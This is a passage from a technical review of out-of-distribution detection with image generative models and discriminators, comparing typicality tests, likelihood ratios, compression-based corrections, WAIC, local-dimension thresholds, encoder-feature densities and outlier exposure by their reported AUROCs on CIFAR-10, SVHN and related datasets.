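Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, extended this test to any model whose likelihood one can compute or approximate. For a batch of *M* images, their score is

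| (1/*M*) Σ −log *p*(*x*ₘ) − H |,

where H is the model's entropy. To set the threshold, they draw 50 batches of *M* images at random from held-out ID images, compute the score of each batch, and take the 99th percentile.

The test is stronger on batches because averaging reduces random variation but does not reduce a systematic difference. In the earlier experiments, a flow averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on unseen CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN. Suppose the scores of single CIFAR-10 images have a standard deviation of 0.6. An average SVHN image is then 1.8 standard deviations from the CIFAR-10 average, too close to flag if only 1 per cent of ID images may cause false alarms. The average score of ten images has a standard deviation of 0.19, so the same gap is more than five standard deviations.

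Nalisnick and colleagues used a Glow flow trained on CIFAR-10 to flag 42 per cent of two-image SVHN batches and all ten-image batches, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. With a flow trained on FashionMNIST, they flagged 14 per cent of two-image MNIST batches and all ten-image batches.

Batches help only if their images share a source. If half the images are unusually simple and half are unusually complex, the deviations cancel. A system that screens one image at a time has no batch to average. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, tested the single-image version with a flow trained on CIFAR-10. The test's AUROC was 0.845 against SVHN, 0.576 against CIFAR-100 and 0.458 against CelebA. Their table of rival methods lists 0.420 for the typicality test against SVHN, but that number matches the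 42 per cent of pairs that were flagged and is not an AUROC.

Larger batches do not help when two collections have the same average log-likelihood. With the CIFAR-10 flow, the test flagged only about 20 per cent of CIFAR-100 batches, even at 150 images per batch. A flow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR images an average closer to the training average than it gave unseen faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and accept the faces. The choice of model also matters. On NotMNIST, a collection of letters, the test flagged 1 per cent of batches of 25 when it used a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, but 99 per cent of batches of two when it used a VAE.

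Some of these experiments fit typical-set theory poorly. Under the theory, H should be estimated from the model's own samples, but estimating it from training images worked better. With the FashionMNIST flow, the typicality test flagged every NotMNIST batch of 25 when H was estimated from training images, but none when it was estimated from samples. An ordinary t-test for a difference in average log-likelihood also did about as well as the typicality test, flagging 44 per cent of SVHN pairs and every batch of ten. The successes are therefore good evidence that the average log-likelihoods differ, but weaker evidence for the theory.

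Even a typical log-density reveals little about a single input. A list of 3,072 ones lies exactly √3,072 from the centre of the normal distribution, which is a typical distance, but independent random draws would never produce it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every score of this kind misses some outliers. A test by Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, would catch the list of ones. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the test transforms training images into sequences of white noise, then flags any input whose transformed sequence does not look like white noise, such as a row of identical ones.

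### Overlapping supports and estimation error

According to the typical-set explanation, images of house numbers could have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution and still almost never be sampled from it, because they occupy so little volume. Zhang and colleagues object that this would place house numbers inside the support of CIFAR-10. If the two supports overlap, some images could have come from either source, so no test can separate the sources perfectly.

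When the in- and out-distributions overlap, a wrong model can also detect out-of-distribution inputs better than the true one. In one experiment, a pretrained Glow flow served as the true source, so its density was exactly right by definition. A second flow was trained on 40,000 images generated by the first, with CelebA as the out-distribution. The second flow fitted the source worse, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but its AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true density.

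They also argue that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary. Suppose a source tosses 100 biased coins that each land heads three times in four. The typical set contains sequences with about 75 heads. It excludes the sequence of 100 heads, even though that is 3²⁵ times, or nearly a trillion times, as probable as any single sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of the set's sequences with the all-heads sequence would keep the set the same size and make it slightly more probable. The typical set's size and probability therefore cannot justify flagging the all-heads sequence. Flagging it is justified only if some other plausible source, such as a two-headed coin, produces it more often.

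Overlap between two distributions makes some detection error unavoidable, but that error can be tiny, which weakens the argument from overlap. For example, a source that produces only points very close to the centre of the 3,072-dimensional normal distribution overlaps with it in support, yet a threshold on distance from the centre separates the two almost without error. The true density ranks them the wrong way round because it is highest near the centre, so a wrong model could easily do better. Neither the unavoidable error nor the possibility that a wrong model does better shows that the typical-set explanation is false.

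Zhang and colleagues' own explanation, estimation error, is a more convincing argument. They take images of house numbers to lie outside the support of CIFAR-10, as in the objection that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem discuss, so a model that gives these images any density must be wrong.

A very small error in the model can make images outside the support more probable than genuine ones. Suppose the true source picks uniformly from a million images, and a model moves one ten-thousandth of the probability to 100 images outside the support. Each of those 100 then has a probability of one in a million, slightly more than each genuine image. The model generates one of them once in 10,000 samples on average, and its average log-likelihood on genuine images falls by 0.0001 nats. Ordinary measures of model quality would not reveal the problem. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of separate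 supports is untestable.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, agree that the supports probably don't overlap, but they object to blaming poor fit. They found that flows also give some OOD images higher likelihoods than their own samples, which poor fit can't explain because a model fits its own samples perfectly. Both accounts can be right. Estimation error explains why the trained model gives house numbers any density at all, and that density can be high without the model generating house numbers because it covers a small volume.

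Typical-set theory also predicts more concentration than measurements have found. In the normal distribution above, the standard deviation of 39 nats equals 0.018 bits per dimension. If the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images were that concentrated, the gap of 1.075 bits to SVHN would be almost 60 standard deviations, and one image would be enough to detect the difference. The 42 per cent detection rate on pairs implies a much wider spread, and Guth and colleagues also found wide variation among ImageNet photographs. Any band that accepts most natural photographs must therefore be broad, so many images from other sources could also fall within it.

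### Rare values of several statistics

The typicality test assumes that the average log-likelihood is also a common one. If half the training images score near 2 bits per dimension and half near 4, an image that scores 3 matches the average and looks typical, even though no training image scores near 3. Density-of-states estimation, which Morningstar and colleagues proposed in 2021, avoids this assumption by learning which values are common. The simplified version that Zhang and colleagues describe fits a second, one-dimensional density to the training images' log-likelihoods and flags any image whose log-likelihood is rare under it.

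The full method applies the same idea to several statistics of the model jointly. A second statistic might separate two datasets with identical log-likelihoods, such as CelebA and CIFAR-10 under the flow above. The method relies on an OOD image having an unusual value, or an unusual combination of values, among the chosen statistics. In Morningstar and colleagues' experiments, the alternative statistics did not beat the plain log-likelihood on every out-distribution.

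### Comparing with a background model

Ren and colleagues (2019) proposed training a second model to represent the parts of an image that don't help to identify its source. The score is the log of a likelihood ratio,

log *p*(*x*) − log *p*_background(*x*),

and low values are suspicious. The background model trains on ID images in which random pixels have been replaced, which damages the shape of the objects but preserves much of the background. The method assumes that both models predict the background equally well, so that its contribution cancels.

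A simplified example shows how this would help. Suppose a picture of a coat has 400 black background pixels and 384 clothing pixels, while a digit has 650 background pixels and 134 ink pixels. Both models use 0.2 bits per background pixel. The main model uses 4 bits per clothing pixel and the background model uses 6. Both use 5 bits per ink pixel, since neither has learned ink. The main model uses 1,616 bits for the coat and 800 for the digit, so it assigns the digit a higher probability. But it uses 768 fewer bits than the background model on the coat and the same number on the digit, so the ratio correctly ranks the coat higher.

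Ren and colleagues, as cited by Serrà and colleagues, reported an AUROC of 0.997 for FashionMNIST against MNIST and 0.912 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The second result did not carry over to the flow that Kamkari and colleagues tested, where the method scored 0.299 against SVHN, still far worse than guessing. The method also requires choosing how many pixels to replace and how strongly to regularise the background model, and poor choices may leave the two models with different errors on the background.

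The background model supplies a guess at the density of OOD images, the missing term in Bayes' rule. Zhang and colleagues note that a likelihood ratio is the best possible test when that guess is right, but loses power when the OOD images come from a different source.

### Subtracting the compressed file size

Serrà and colleagues replaced the background model with an ordinary image compressor. They averaged random-noise images over blocks of increasing size, from single pixels to the whole image, to confirm that simplicity raises the likelihood. The log-likelihood under a CIFAR-10 flow rose as the images became simpler. Across all their image collections, the log-likelihoods of models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated with compressed file size at −0.9 or stronger. File size alone separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN about as badly as the flow did, with an AUROC of 0.077 compared with 0.083.

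Their corrected score is

*S*(*x*) = −log₂ *p*(*x*) − *L*(*x*),

where both terms are in bits per dimension and *L* is the size of the losslessly compressed image. A higher *S* is more suspicious. If a photograph needs 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 bits as a compressed file, its score is −1.0. If a house number needs 2.4 and 2.6, its score is −0.2, so it is now more suspicious than the photograph despite its higher density. This is again a likelihood ratio, because a lossless compressor that uses *n* bits for an image implicitly assigns it a probability of 2⁻ⁿ. The method assumes that a general-purpose compressor is a reasonable model of images from elsewhere, and that the trained model saves more bits on ID images than on others.

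With a Glow flow and the FLIF compressor, the correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950, and against CelebA from 0.621 to 0.863. The improvement on CIFAR-100 was smaller, from 0.582 to 0.736. Even that gain is somewhat overstated, because Serrà and colleagues compared the OOD images with the flow's training images. The same comparison gave an AUROC of 0.618 for unseen CIFAR-10 images, where an ideal detector would give 0.5.

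The choice of compressor can determine whether the method works at all. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. The size of the flow also matters. A small Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.765 against SVHN, and the largest had an AUROC of 0.950.

The correction can also make a working detector worse. Kamkari and colleagues trained a flow on SVHN, and its log-likelihood alone detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.987. Subtracting the compressed size lowered the AUROC to 0.771. In this case, complexity helps identify out-of-distribution images, and the correction partly removes its effect on the score.

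### Penalising disagreement between models

If several models train on the same images from different random starting points, they should agree about familiar images and may disagree about unfamiliar ones. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used this idea in a score based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion,

WAIC(*x*) = average of log *p*(*x*) − variance of log *p*(*x*),

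with both taken across the models. They trained five Glow flows on CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 0.075 for a single flow to 1.00 against SVHN, and from 0.756 to 0.997 against CelebA.

Choi and colleagues were surprised by these results and argued that the method should not work. They fitted ten normal distributions to resampled draws from a single normal distribution and found that WAIC was still highest at the centre, where draws almost never occur, so the penalty does not help identify the typical set. They tentatively suggested that the method succeeded because SVHN differs so much from CIFAR-10 that the SVHN likelihoods depend heavily on each flow's initialization.

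The size of the penalty also depends on the units. The earlier averages correspond to log-likelihoods of about −7,400 nats for a CIFAR-10 photograph and −5,100 for a house number. If the log-likelihoods from five flows have a standard deviation of 20 nats for the photograph and 60 for the house number, the variances are 400 and 3,600. The scores become −7,800 and −8,700, so the photograph correctly ranks higher. But converting the log-likelihoods to bits per dimension first reduces the house number's variance to less than 0.001, and the penalty has almost no effect.

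This result has proved hard to reproduce. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five flows of their own, and all SVHN scores either overlapped with the CIFAR-10 scores or were higher. They tried changing the optimiser and stopping training early, but neither made a difference. Even in the original experiments, WAIC did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10 photographs turned upside down, with an AUROC of 0.504. Flipping an image leaves most relations between neighbouring pixels unchanged, so all five models probably make the same error.

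### Two thresholds: density and local dimension

Kamkari and colleagues use the local intrinsic dimension to recognise high density in a small volume directly. This is the number of independent directions in which the model's distribution extends around an image. For example, a sheet has dimension 2 and a thread has dimension 1.

Their three-dimensional example has a sheet of ID points and a thread of OOD points. Both extend about 1 unit along their long directions and 0.0001 units across their thin ones. If the thread receives one thousandth of the total probability, the model rarely generates a point from it. But the thread is thin in two directions and the sheet in only one, so the density at the centre of the thread is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet. A density threshold low enough to accept the sheet would therefore also accept the thread, but the thread's lower dimension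 distinguishes it from the sheet.

The detector accepts an image only if both its log-likelihood and its estimated local dimension are high enough. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate the dimension by moving the image's noise vector slightly and counting the independent directions in which the image changes by more than a cutoff calibrated on training images. For a diffusion model, they make many slightly noisy copies of the image and find the directions in which the model would move them to remove the noise. These directions should point towards the data manifold, not along it, so subtracting the number of independent directions from the number of pixel values gives an estimate of the local dimension.

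With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test reached an AUROC of 0.936 against SVHN, compared with 0.063 for density alone. It also kept the score of 0.987 in the reverse direction, because the density threshold still rejects complex images. However, the AUROC is optimistic. Many pairs of thresholds give the same false-alarm rate, and the calculation uses whichever pair catches the most OOD images. An operator who doesn't know the out-distribution can't identify that pair.

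The method assumes that OOD images have either a low density or a low local dimension. It therefore helps little when the in-distribution and OOD images are similarly complex. The flow scored 0.655 against CelebA, and a diffusion model scored 0.560 against CIFAR-100 in a later comparison. The dimension estimates for diffusion models also differ greatly from those of established methods. Kamkari and colleagues argue that this matters little because detection only requires ranking the images correctly.

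### How the corrections compare

The original results came from different models and datasets. Two later studies allow a fairer comparison because each applied several corrections to one kind of model. Kamkari and colleagues used a flow, and *Resultant* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used VAEs. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ID and SVHN as OOD, then with the two swapped.

| Score | Originally reported, CIFAR-10 against SVHN | Flow, Kamkari and colleagues: original / swapped | VAE, Li and colleagues: original / swapped |
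|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood alone | – | 0.063 / 0.987 | 0.249 / 0.999 |
| Ratio to background model | 0.912 | 0.299 / 0.302 | 0.298 / 0.979 |
| Compressed size subtracted | 0.950 | 0.835 / 0.771 | 0.757 / 0.993 |
| WAIC | 1.000 | not tested | 0.943 / 0.969 |
| Two thresholds | 0.936 | 0.936 / 0.987 | not tested |

Every correction improves on plain density for the difficult arrangement of a dataset pair, though in some cases by much less than first reported. Most do worse than plain density when the two datasets are swapped. Kamkari and colleagues suggest that researchers had tuned their methods to the well-known failures and left out the easy pairs, where density already works.

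*Resultant* proposes that a correction should never do worse than the likelihood it replaces. Its method replaces a VAE's fixed distribution over codes with one fitted to the codes of the training images. It also adds a complexity term that is largest for images about as complex as the training data and falls for simpler or more complex ones. The method scored 0.945 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.999 with the two swapped, but only 0.530 for CIFAR-10 against a collection of traffic signs.

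The near-perfect scores from 2018 to 2021 are therefore mainly of historical interest. In the 2026 comparison by Javid and colleagues, three of these older corrections had average AUROCs near 0.70, well below the average for their own DUO detector.

### Density in the features of a pretrained encoder

All these corrections try to remove the influence of pixel-level detail after a model has learned it. An alternative is to discard much of that detail beforehand by passing each image through a pretrained encoder and fitting the density to the resulting features. The encoder turns each image into a list of perhaps 500 to 2,000 numbers, and images with similar content should have similar lists. This approach assumes that the encoder preserves the differences that matter to the operator.

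Two results from 2025 supported the idea. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* reports that Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on the features of a small classifier. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the model's log-likelihood scored 0.939 against SVHN and 0.885 against CIFAR-100, without a correction for complexity. Ding and colleagues used a similar approach on ImageNet. When they gave the model class labels, it matched detectors trained with labels.

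The 2026 *Tippett-minimum* study compared three encoders: CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions; DINOv2; and ResNet-50, an image classifier. It fitted separate diffusion models to each encoder's features. It also tested a much simpler score, the distance from an image's features to those of its nearest training images. The table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as ID. In the last column, the OOD images are CIFAR-10 photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions.

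| Features | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | density | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| DINOv2 | density | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50 | density | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| All three | combined densities | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |
| CLIP | neighbour distance | 0.930 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | neighbour distance | 0.978 | 0.976 | 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | neighbour distance | 0.970 | 0.775 | 0.936 |

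A density model cannot recover information that the encoder has removed, and each encoder removes different information. DINOv2's features change little when an image is blurred or noisy, which helps with recognising objects but makes them nearly useless for detecting corruption.

One can partly predict these weaknesses without OOD data. The study blurred ID images and added noise to them, then measured how far the average log-likelihood fell. The drop ranked six density models in the same order as their AUROCs on corrupted CIFAR-10. This result is encouraging, but it covers only six models, and corrupted CIFAR-10 also includes blur and noise.

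The method combines the encoders by converting each log-likelihood into the share of held-out ID images that score as low or lower, then taking the smallest share. A very low score from one encoder is therefore enough to flag an image. This raises the false alarm rate if the threshold stays the same. If three independent tests each flag 5 per cent of ID images, about 14 per cent of ID images will be flagged by at least one. The method therefore sets its final threshold using the combined scores of held-out ID images.

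Combining the features before fitting a density was less efficient. A single diffusion model trained on all three sets of features scored only 0.617 against CIFAR-100 when its layers had the same relative width as in the separate models. Doubling the width raised the score to 0.895, still below the combined method's 0.942, and the larger model had more than twice as many parameters as the separate models together.

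The comparison with neighbour distance makes it doubtful that density is responsible for the improvement. With DINOv2's features, neighbour distance beats the combined densities on both SVHN and CIFAR-100, and it requires no generative model. The density models do better on corrupted images, mainly because ResNet-50 is among the encoders.

The benefit of features also depends on the training data. With CIFAR-100 as ID, features do better than pixels on near OOD data but worse on far OOD data. Against CIFAR-10 (near), the combined densities score 0.892 and the two-threshold test on pixels scores 0.791. Against SVHN (far), the combined densities score 0.806 and the two-threshold test scores 0.945.

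## What a discriminator learns and what it says about unfamiliar images

A likelihood ratio computed from two density models is affected by the errors of both. A discriminator estimates the same ratio with a single network, without computing a density.

### The optimal discriminator

Suppose the training images have density *p* and a second source, such as a generator or a collection of other photographs, has density *q*. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of images from each. Its output *D*(*x*) estimates the probability that *x* is a training image. The loss is −log *D*(*x*) for a training image and −log(1 − *D*(*x*)) for an image from the second source, so it is largest for confident errors.

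At any one image *x*, the expected loss is proportional to

−*p*(*x*) log *D* − *q*(*x*) log(1 − *D*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *D* to zero gives *p*(*x*)/*D* = *q*(*x*)/(1 − *D*), so the output with the lowest loss is

*D**(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / (*p*(*x*) + *q*(*x*)).

For example, if a small region contains 300 training images and 100 others, the best output there is 0.75. Rearranging the formula gives *D**/(1 − *D**) = *p*/*q*. The output therefore determines the ratio of the two densities, but not either density alone. Training with unequal numbers of images from the two sources changes the outputs but not how they rank images.

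This ratio is the quantity needed to apply Bayes' rule, provided that *q* describes the OOD images the detector will meet. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that a discriminator is then sufficient for detection. Li and colleagues point out that the ratio, unlike a density, does not depend on the scale of measurement, because changing the scale multiplies *p* and *q* by the same factor at any given image.

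### High outputs far from both sources

The ratio carries no information about whether either source ever produces anything like *x*. Suppose that each input is a single number, that the training values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the second source has the same spread but a mean of 1.13. At −11.68, *p* is about 10⁻³⁰ and *q* is about 10⁻³⁶. Fewer than one training value in 10³⁰ falls that low, and the second source reaches that region even more rarely. Yet the optimal output is

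10⁻³⁰ / (10⁻³⁰ + 10⁻³⁶) ≈ 0.999999.

At 0, where the training density is highest, the discriminator's output is only 0.65. A threshold on that output strict enough to reject −11.68 would also reject practically every training value, whereas a threshold on *p* would easily reject −11.68. The output at −11.68 is correct in that, if these two sources were the only ones possible, the value would almost certainly have come from the training distribution, but it doesn't measure how near the value is to the training data.

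Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from SVHN house numbers, then set its threshold to accept 95 per cent of CIFAR-10. It accepted every image of uniformly random pixels but rejected 94 per cent of images made by smoothing such noise. The network may have learned to treat fine detail as evidence for CIFAR-10, because house numbers are mostly smooth. Random pixels have more fine detail than any photograph, so it would accept them.

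Where both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0. Neither source supplies images from this region, so the network's output there does not affect the loss. Two networks with the same loss could output 0.01 and 0.99 for the same unfamiliar image, depending on their architecture and initial weights. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend a second source whose support covers all of pixel space. The optimal output is then defined everywhere and is 0 wherever the training density is zero.

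### Density as discrimination against noise

Uniformly random pixels meet that requirement. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the noise has density 1 everywhere, and the optimal discriminator is *p*(*x*)/(*p*(*x*) + 1), which increases with *p*(*x*) and so ranks images exactly as the density does. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that two scores related in this way have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions, and the same miss rate when their thresholds accept the same share of ID images. A detector based on the exact density is therefore equivalent to an optimal discriminator between training images and uniform noise.

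The same argument applies to likelihood ratios, because *p*/(*p* + *q*) increases with *p*/*q*. For example, Ren and colleagues' background-model score ranks images in the same order as an optimal discriminator that distinguishes in-distribution images from copies with randomly replaced pixels.

Estimating density is equivalent to training a classifier to tell the data from uniform noise, which is another way to see why density is a poor detector. Few people would expect a classifier trained to tell photographs from television static to recognise house numbers as unfamiliar. The equivalence also explains why density depends on the scale of measurement. Noise that is uniform in brightness is not uniform in squared brightness, so changing the scale changes the noise that the data are compared with.

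These results are asymptotic: they describe the optimum a model would reach with unlimited data and perfect training. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that a real model may approach this optimum arbitrarily slowly, and that its architecture can favour some solutions over others. To test how practice differs from theory, they trained a discriminator to separate CIFAR-10 from uniform noise. Its AUROC was 1.000 on noise but averaged 0.459 on seven other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. The likelihoods of a PixelCNN++ and a VAE also had AUROCs of 1.000 on noise, but averaged 0.571 and 0.580 on the other seven datasets.

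The averages hide large differences between the discriminator and PixelCNN++ on individual collections, even though both methods have the same optimum. On SVHN, the discriminator scored 0.712 and PixelCNN++ scored 0.071. On LSUN, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes, the order was reversed, with the discriminator at 0.347 and PixelCNN++ at 0.890.

Telling training images from random noise was too easy a task for the discriminator. Its loss fell almost to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), leaving little more to learn from. Random noise essentially never produces a picture, so no training example corrects the discriminator's output on other kinds of images. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the remaining differences between methods to random fluctuation. That is plausible for the discriminator but less so for PixelCNN++, because many kinds of density model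 share its preference for simple images.

### Distributions that barely overlap

A discriminator can separate its two sources well and still give the wrong output for points far from both. Noise is an extreme case of this problem. Suppose the training points cluster around (0, 0) in the plane and the second source's points cluster around (20, 20), both with a standard deviation of 1. A network that uses only the first coordinate can separate them with an average loss below 0.0001, so using the second as well would barely reduce the loss. At (0, 20), this network's output will be close to 1, but the optimal output is 0.5 because the two densities are equal there.

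Researchers who estimate density ratios call this gap between distributions a density chasm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, encountered it when they used a discriminator's estimate of *p*/*q* as a detection score. Adding Gaussian noise to the second set of images would give *q* support everywhere, as they wanted, but a classifier could then separate the sets by noise level alone. So they added the same noise to the ID images, and the AUROC became higher and much steadier from one epoch to the next.

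They also mixed ID images into the second set. An earlier paper, *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues, 2011), helps to explain the benefit. It studied methods that fit the ratio *p*/*q* directly, as a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on data points, which is easier than estimating the two densities separately. But the larger the ratio's maximum, the more slowly the estimates converge, and the maximum can be infinite even in simple cases. If both distributions are normal with mean 0 and *q* is narrower, *q* falls faster than *p* in the tails and the ratio grows without limit.

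Yamada and colleagues replace the ratio with

*p*(*x*) / (α*p*(*x*) + (1 − α)*q*(*x*)),

which can't exceed 1/α. The denominator is the density of a mixture in which a share α of the points comes from *p*, which is what mixing ID images into the second set produces. The new ratio still rises with *p*/*q*, so a perfect estimate of it would give the same ranking. At α = ½ it is simply twice the optimal discriminator's output. The bound makes estimation more stable, but it would not repair the error at (0, 20), and neither would a little added noise. Both leave that region without training points.

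The choice of second source mattered more in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared small crops from the ID images, enlarged to full size, with 300,000 varied pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web. The enlarged crops keep the local texture but lose much of the content. With CIFAR-10 as ID, both sources worked against SVHN, with AUROCs of 0.980 for the crops and 0.982 for the web pictures, but against LSUN the crops scored 0.370 and the web pictures 0.973. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the crops did better against both SVHN (0.982 to 0.879) and LSUN (0.950 to 0.838).

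The discriminator trained on web pictures, which estimates the ratio directly, also outscored two earlier methods that divide one generative model's density by another's on four of the six dataset pairs. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it scored 0.859, while the earlier methods, which used the same web collection to train their generative models, scored 0.668 and 0.635.

### A GAN's discriminator during training

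In a GAN, the second source is the generator, whose images become more like the training data as training proceeds. At first the generator produces shapeless blotches, which the discriminator can reject using crude cues. As the images improve, the discriminator has to find subtler cues. This might help it learn the boundary of the training distribution, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

If training makes the generator perfect, *q* equals *p*, and the discriminator's optimal output is ½ for every image that either source can produce. For all other images, both densities are zero and the optimal output is undetermined. Kong and Ramanan (2021) note in *OpenGAN* that a perfectly trained generator makes its discriminator useless for detection.

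The discriminator's ranking of unfamiliar inputs becomes unstable before that point. In the earlier example with single numbers, the optimal output at −11.68 falls from 0.999999 to 0.53 as the generator's mean moves from 1.13 to 0.01, close to the training mean of 0. If the next update overshoots to −0.01, the output falls to 0.47. The change is small, but the ranking reverses, because lower numbers get higher outputs when the generator's mean is above 0 and lower outputs when it is below 0. For OOD values near −11.68, the AUROC would jump from almost 0 to almost 1 between two nearly identical versions of the discriminator. The ranking of unfamiliar inputs thus depends on the generator's small error at that moment. This matters less when the discriminator filters or steers its own generator's output, because it trained on images of that kind.

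An ordinary GAN discriminator can still detect OOD images when the training images are simple enough. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (Ancell, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) used synthetic images of 40 by 40 pixels, which vary in far fewer ways than photographs. Each image showed either noise alone or one bright spot on a noisy background. The OOD images contained an unfamiliar kind of noise or had a picture from another dataset laid over them. The discriminator was about as sensitive to them as a rival method that samples many versions of a network's weights and measures how much their predictions vary.

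### Choosing a version with real outliers

Kong and Ramanan turned a GAN discriminator into a strong detector by choosing, from the versions saved during training, the one that best separated ID images from a validation set of real outliers, meaning OOD images available before the detector goes into use. Choosing the last version or the one with the lowest training error did not work.

They tested this by splitting a dataset's classes into ID and OOD groups, such as the digits 0 to 5 and 6 to 9. They trained one GAN to generate images and another to generate lists of features like those computed by a classifier trained only on the ID classes. The second GAN's discriminator therefore took features as input instead of images. The table gives AUROCs for both discriminators and for the distance to the nearest training image in the classifier's feature space. TinyImageNet contains small photographs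 from 200 ImageNet classes.

| Collection | Neighbour distance, features | Discriminator, pixels | Discriminator, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.981 | 0.987 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | 0.888 | 0.881 | 0.988 |
| CIFAR | 0.801 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.692 | 0.795 | 0.907 |

Features helped most on TinyImageNet, where they raised the AUROC from 0.795 to 0.907. The classifier that computed the features had never trained on the OOD classes, so prior exposure can't explain the gain, though it might with a large pretrained encoder. The discriminator also beat neighbour distance on the same features, so the features alone don't explain its success.

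Kong and Ramanan point out that this variant of their method never trains on outliers. That is true of the network's weights, but using validation outliers to pick the best of many saved versions is still a way of learning from them. In the example with single numbers, selecting with validation outliers near −12 would favor a version whose generator had a mean just below 0. That version's discriminator gives its highest outputs to large positive numbers, so it would accept outliers near +12. Kong and Ramanan report that the selected version still performed well when the validation outliers came from a different source than the test outliers. This makes the method more practical, but an operator still needs some outliers and has to hope that future ones differ from the training data in similar ways.

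The full method also trains the discriminator on real outliers. The discriminator learns to reject both these and the generator's output, and the generated examples are meant to cover kinds of outliers that the limited real set misses.

### Training against collections of outliers

A simpler approach is to train the discriminator without a generator, using a collection of real outliers. The results depend heavily on the collection. The table gives AUROCs from Bitterwolf and colleagues for discriminators with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset. In the last three rows, the discriminator shares all but its final layer with a CIFAR-10 classifier, which generally improved detection. OpenImages contains about nine million varied photographs.

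| Second source in training | SVHN | LSUN | Uniform noise | CelebA | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.712 | 0.347 | 1.000 | 0.351 | 0.473 |
| CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent of pixels replaced | 0.551 | 0.661 | 1.000 | 0.485 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | 1.000 | 0.373 | 0.386 | 0.651 | 0.552 |
| OpenImages | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.683 |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.948 |

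The discriminator trained with SVHN as its outliers separates SVHN perfectly but does little better than guessing on most of the other outlier sets. Discriminators trained on large, varied collections generalise much better, but they do poorly on CIFAR-100. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of CIFAR-10, the discriminator trained on OpenImages also accepted 77.5 per cent of CIFAR-100. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, trained without outliers and using its confidence as the score, accepted 60.4 per cent.

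The figure fell to 24.7 per cent with 80 Million Tiny Images as the second source. CIFAR-10 is a subset of that collection, so these outliers resemble CIFAR images in style, and the network can't rely on style to tell them apart. The collection probably also covers many of CIFAR-100's subjects, which would make CIFAR-100 a less independent test than it appears. The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images have since withdrawn it because it contained offensive images.

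Differences in style between the ID images and the outliers can ruin training. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that if the two sets had merely been resized with different methods, the discriminator reached 100 per cent accuracy in training but did not generalise to new OOD collections at all.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, puts the outliers into the training of the classifier itself. It uses a loss introduced by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. The classifier learns the correct labels for ID images, and for outliers it learns to give each of its *K* classes the same probability, 1/*K*. The score of a new image is its highest class probability. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the optimal probability for class *y* is

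*P*(ID | *x*) *P*(*y* | *x*, ID) + (1 − *P*(ID | *x*))/*K*.

With ten classes, an image gets a score of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 when it is equally likely to be ID or an outlier and its class would be certain if it were ID.

This score mixes up two kinds of uncertainty. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so a photograph of that side gets a probability of 1/*K* for each of the *K* countries. If the outliers are poker chips, they get 1/*K* too, so the score cannot distinguish a clear photograph of the coin from one of a poker chip, although a discriminator would do so easily.

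Class information can also help, especially when the test outliers differ from those in training. The discriminator trained on SVHN averaged an AUROC of 0.585 on seven other collections. Multiplying its output by the classifier's highest class probability, so that an image needed both to be high to pass, raised the average to 0.902.

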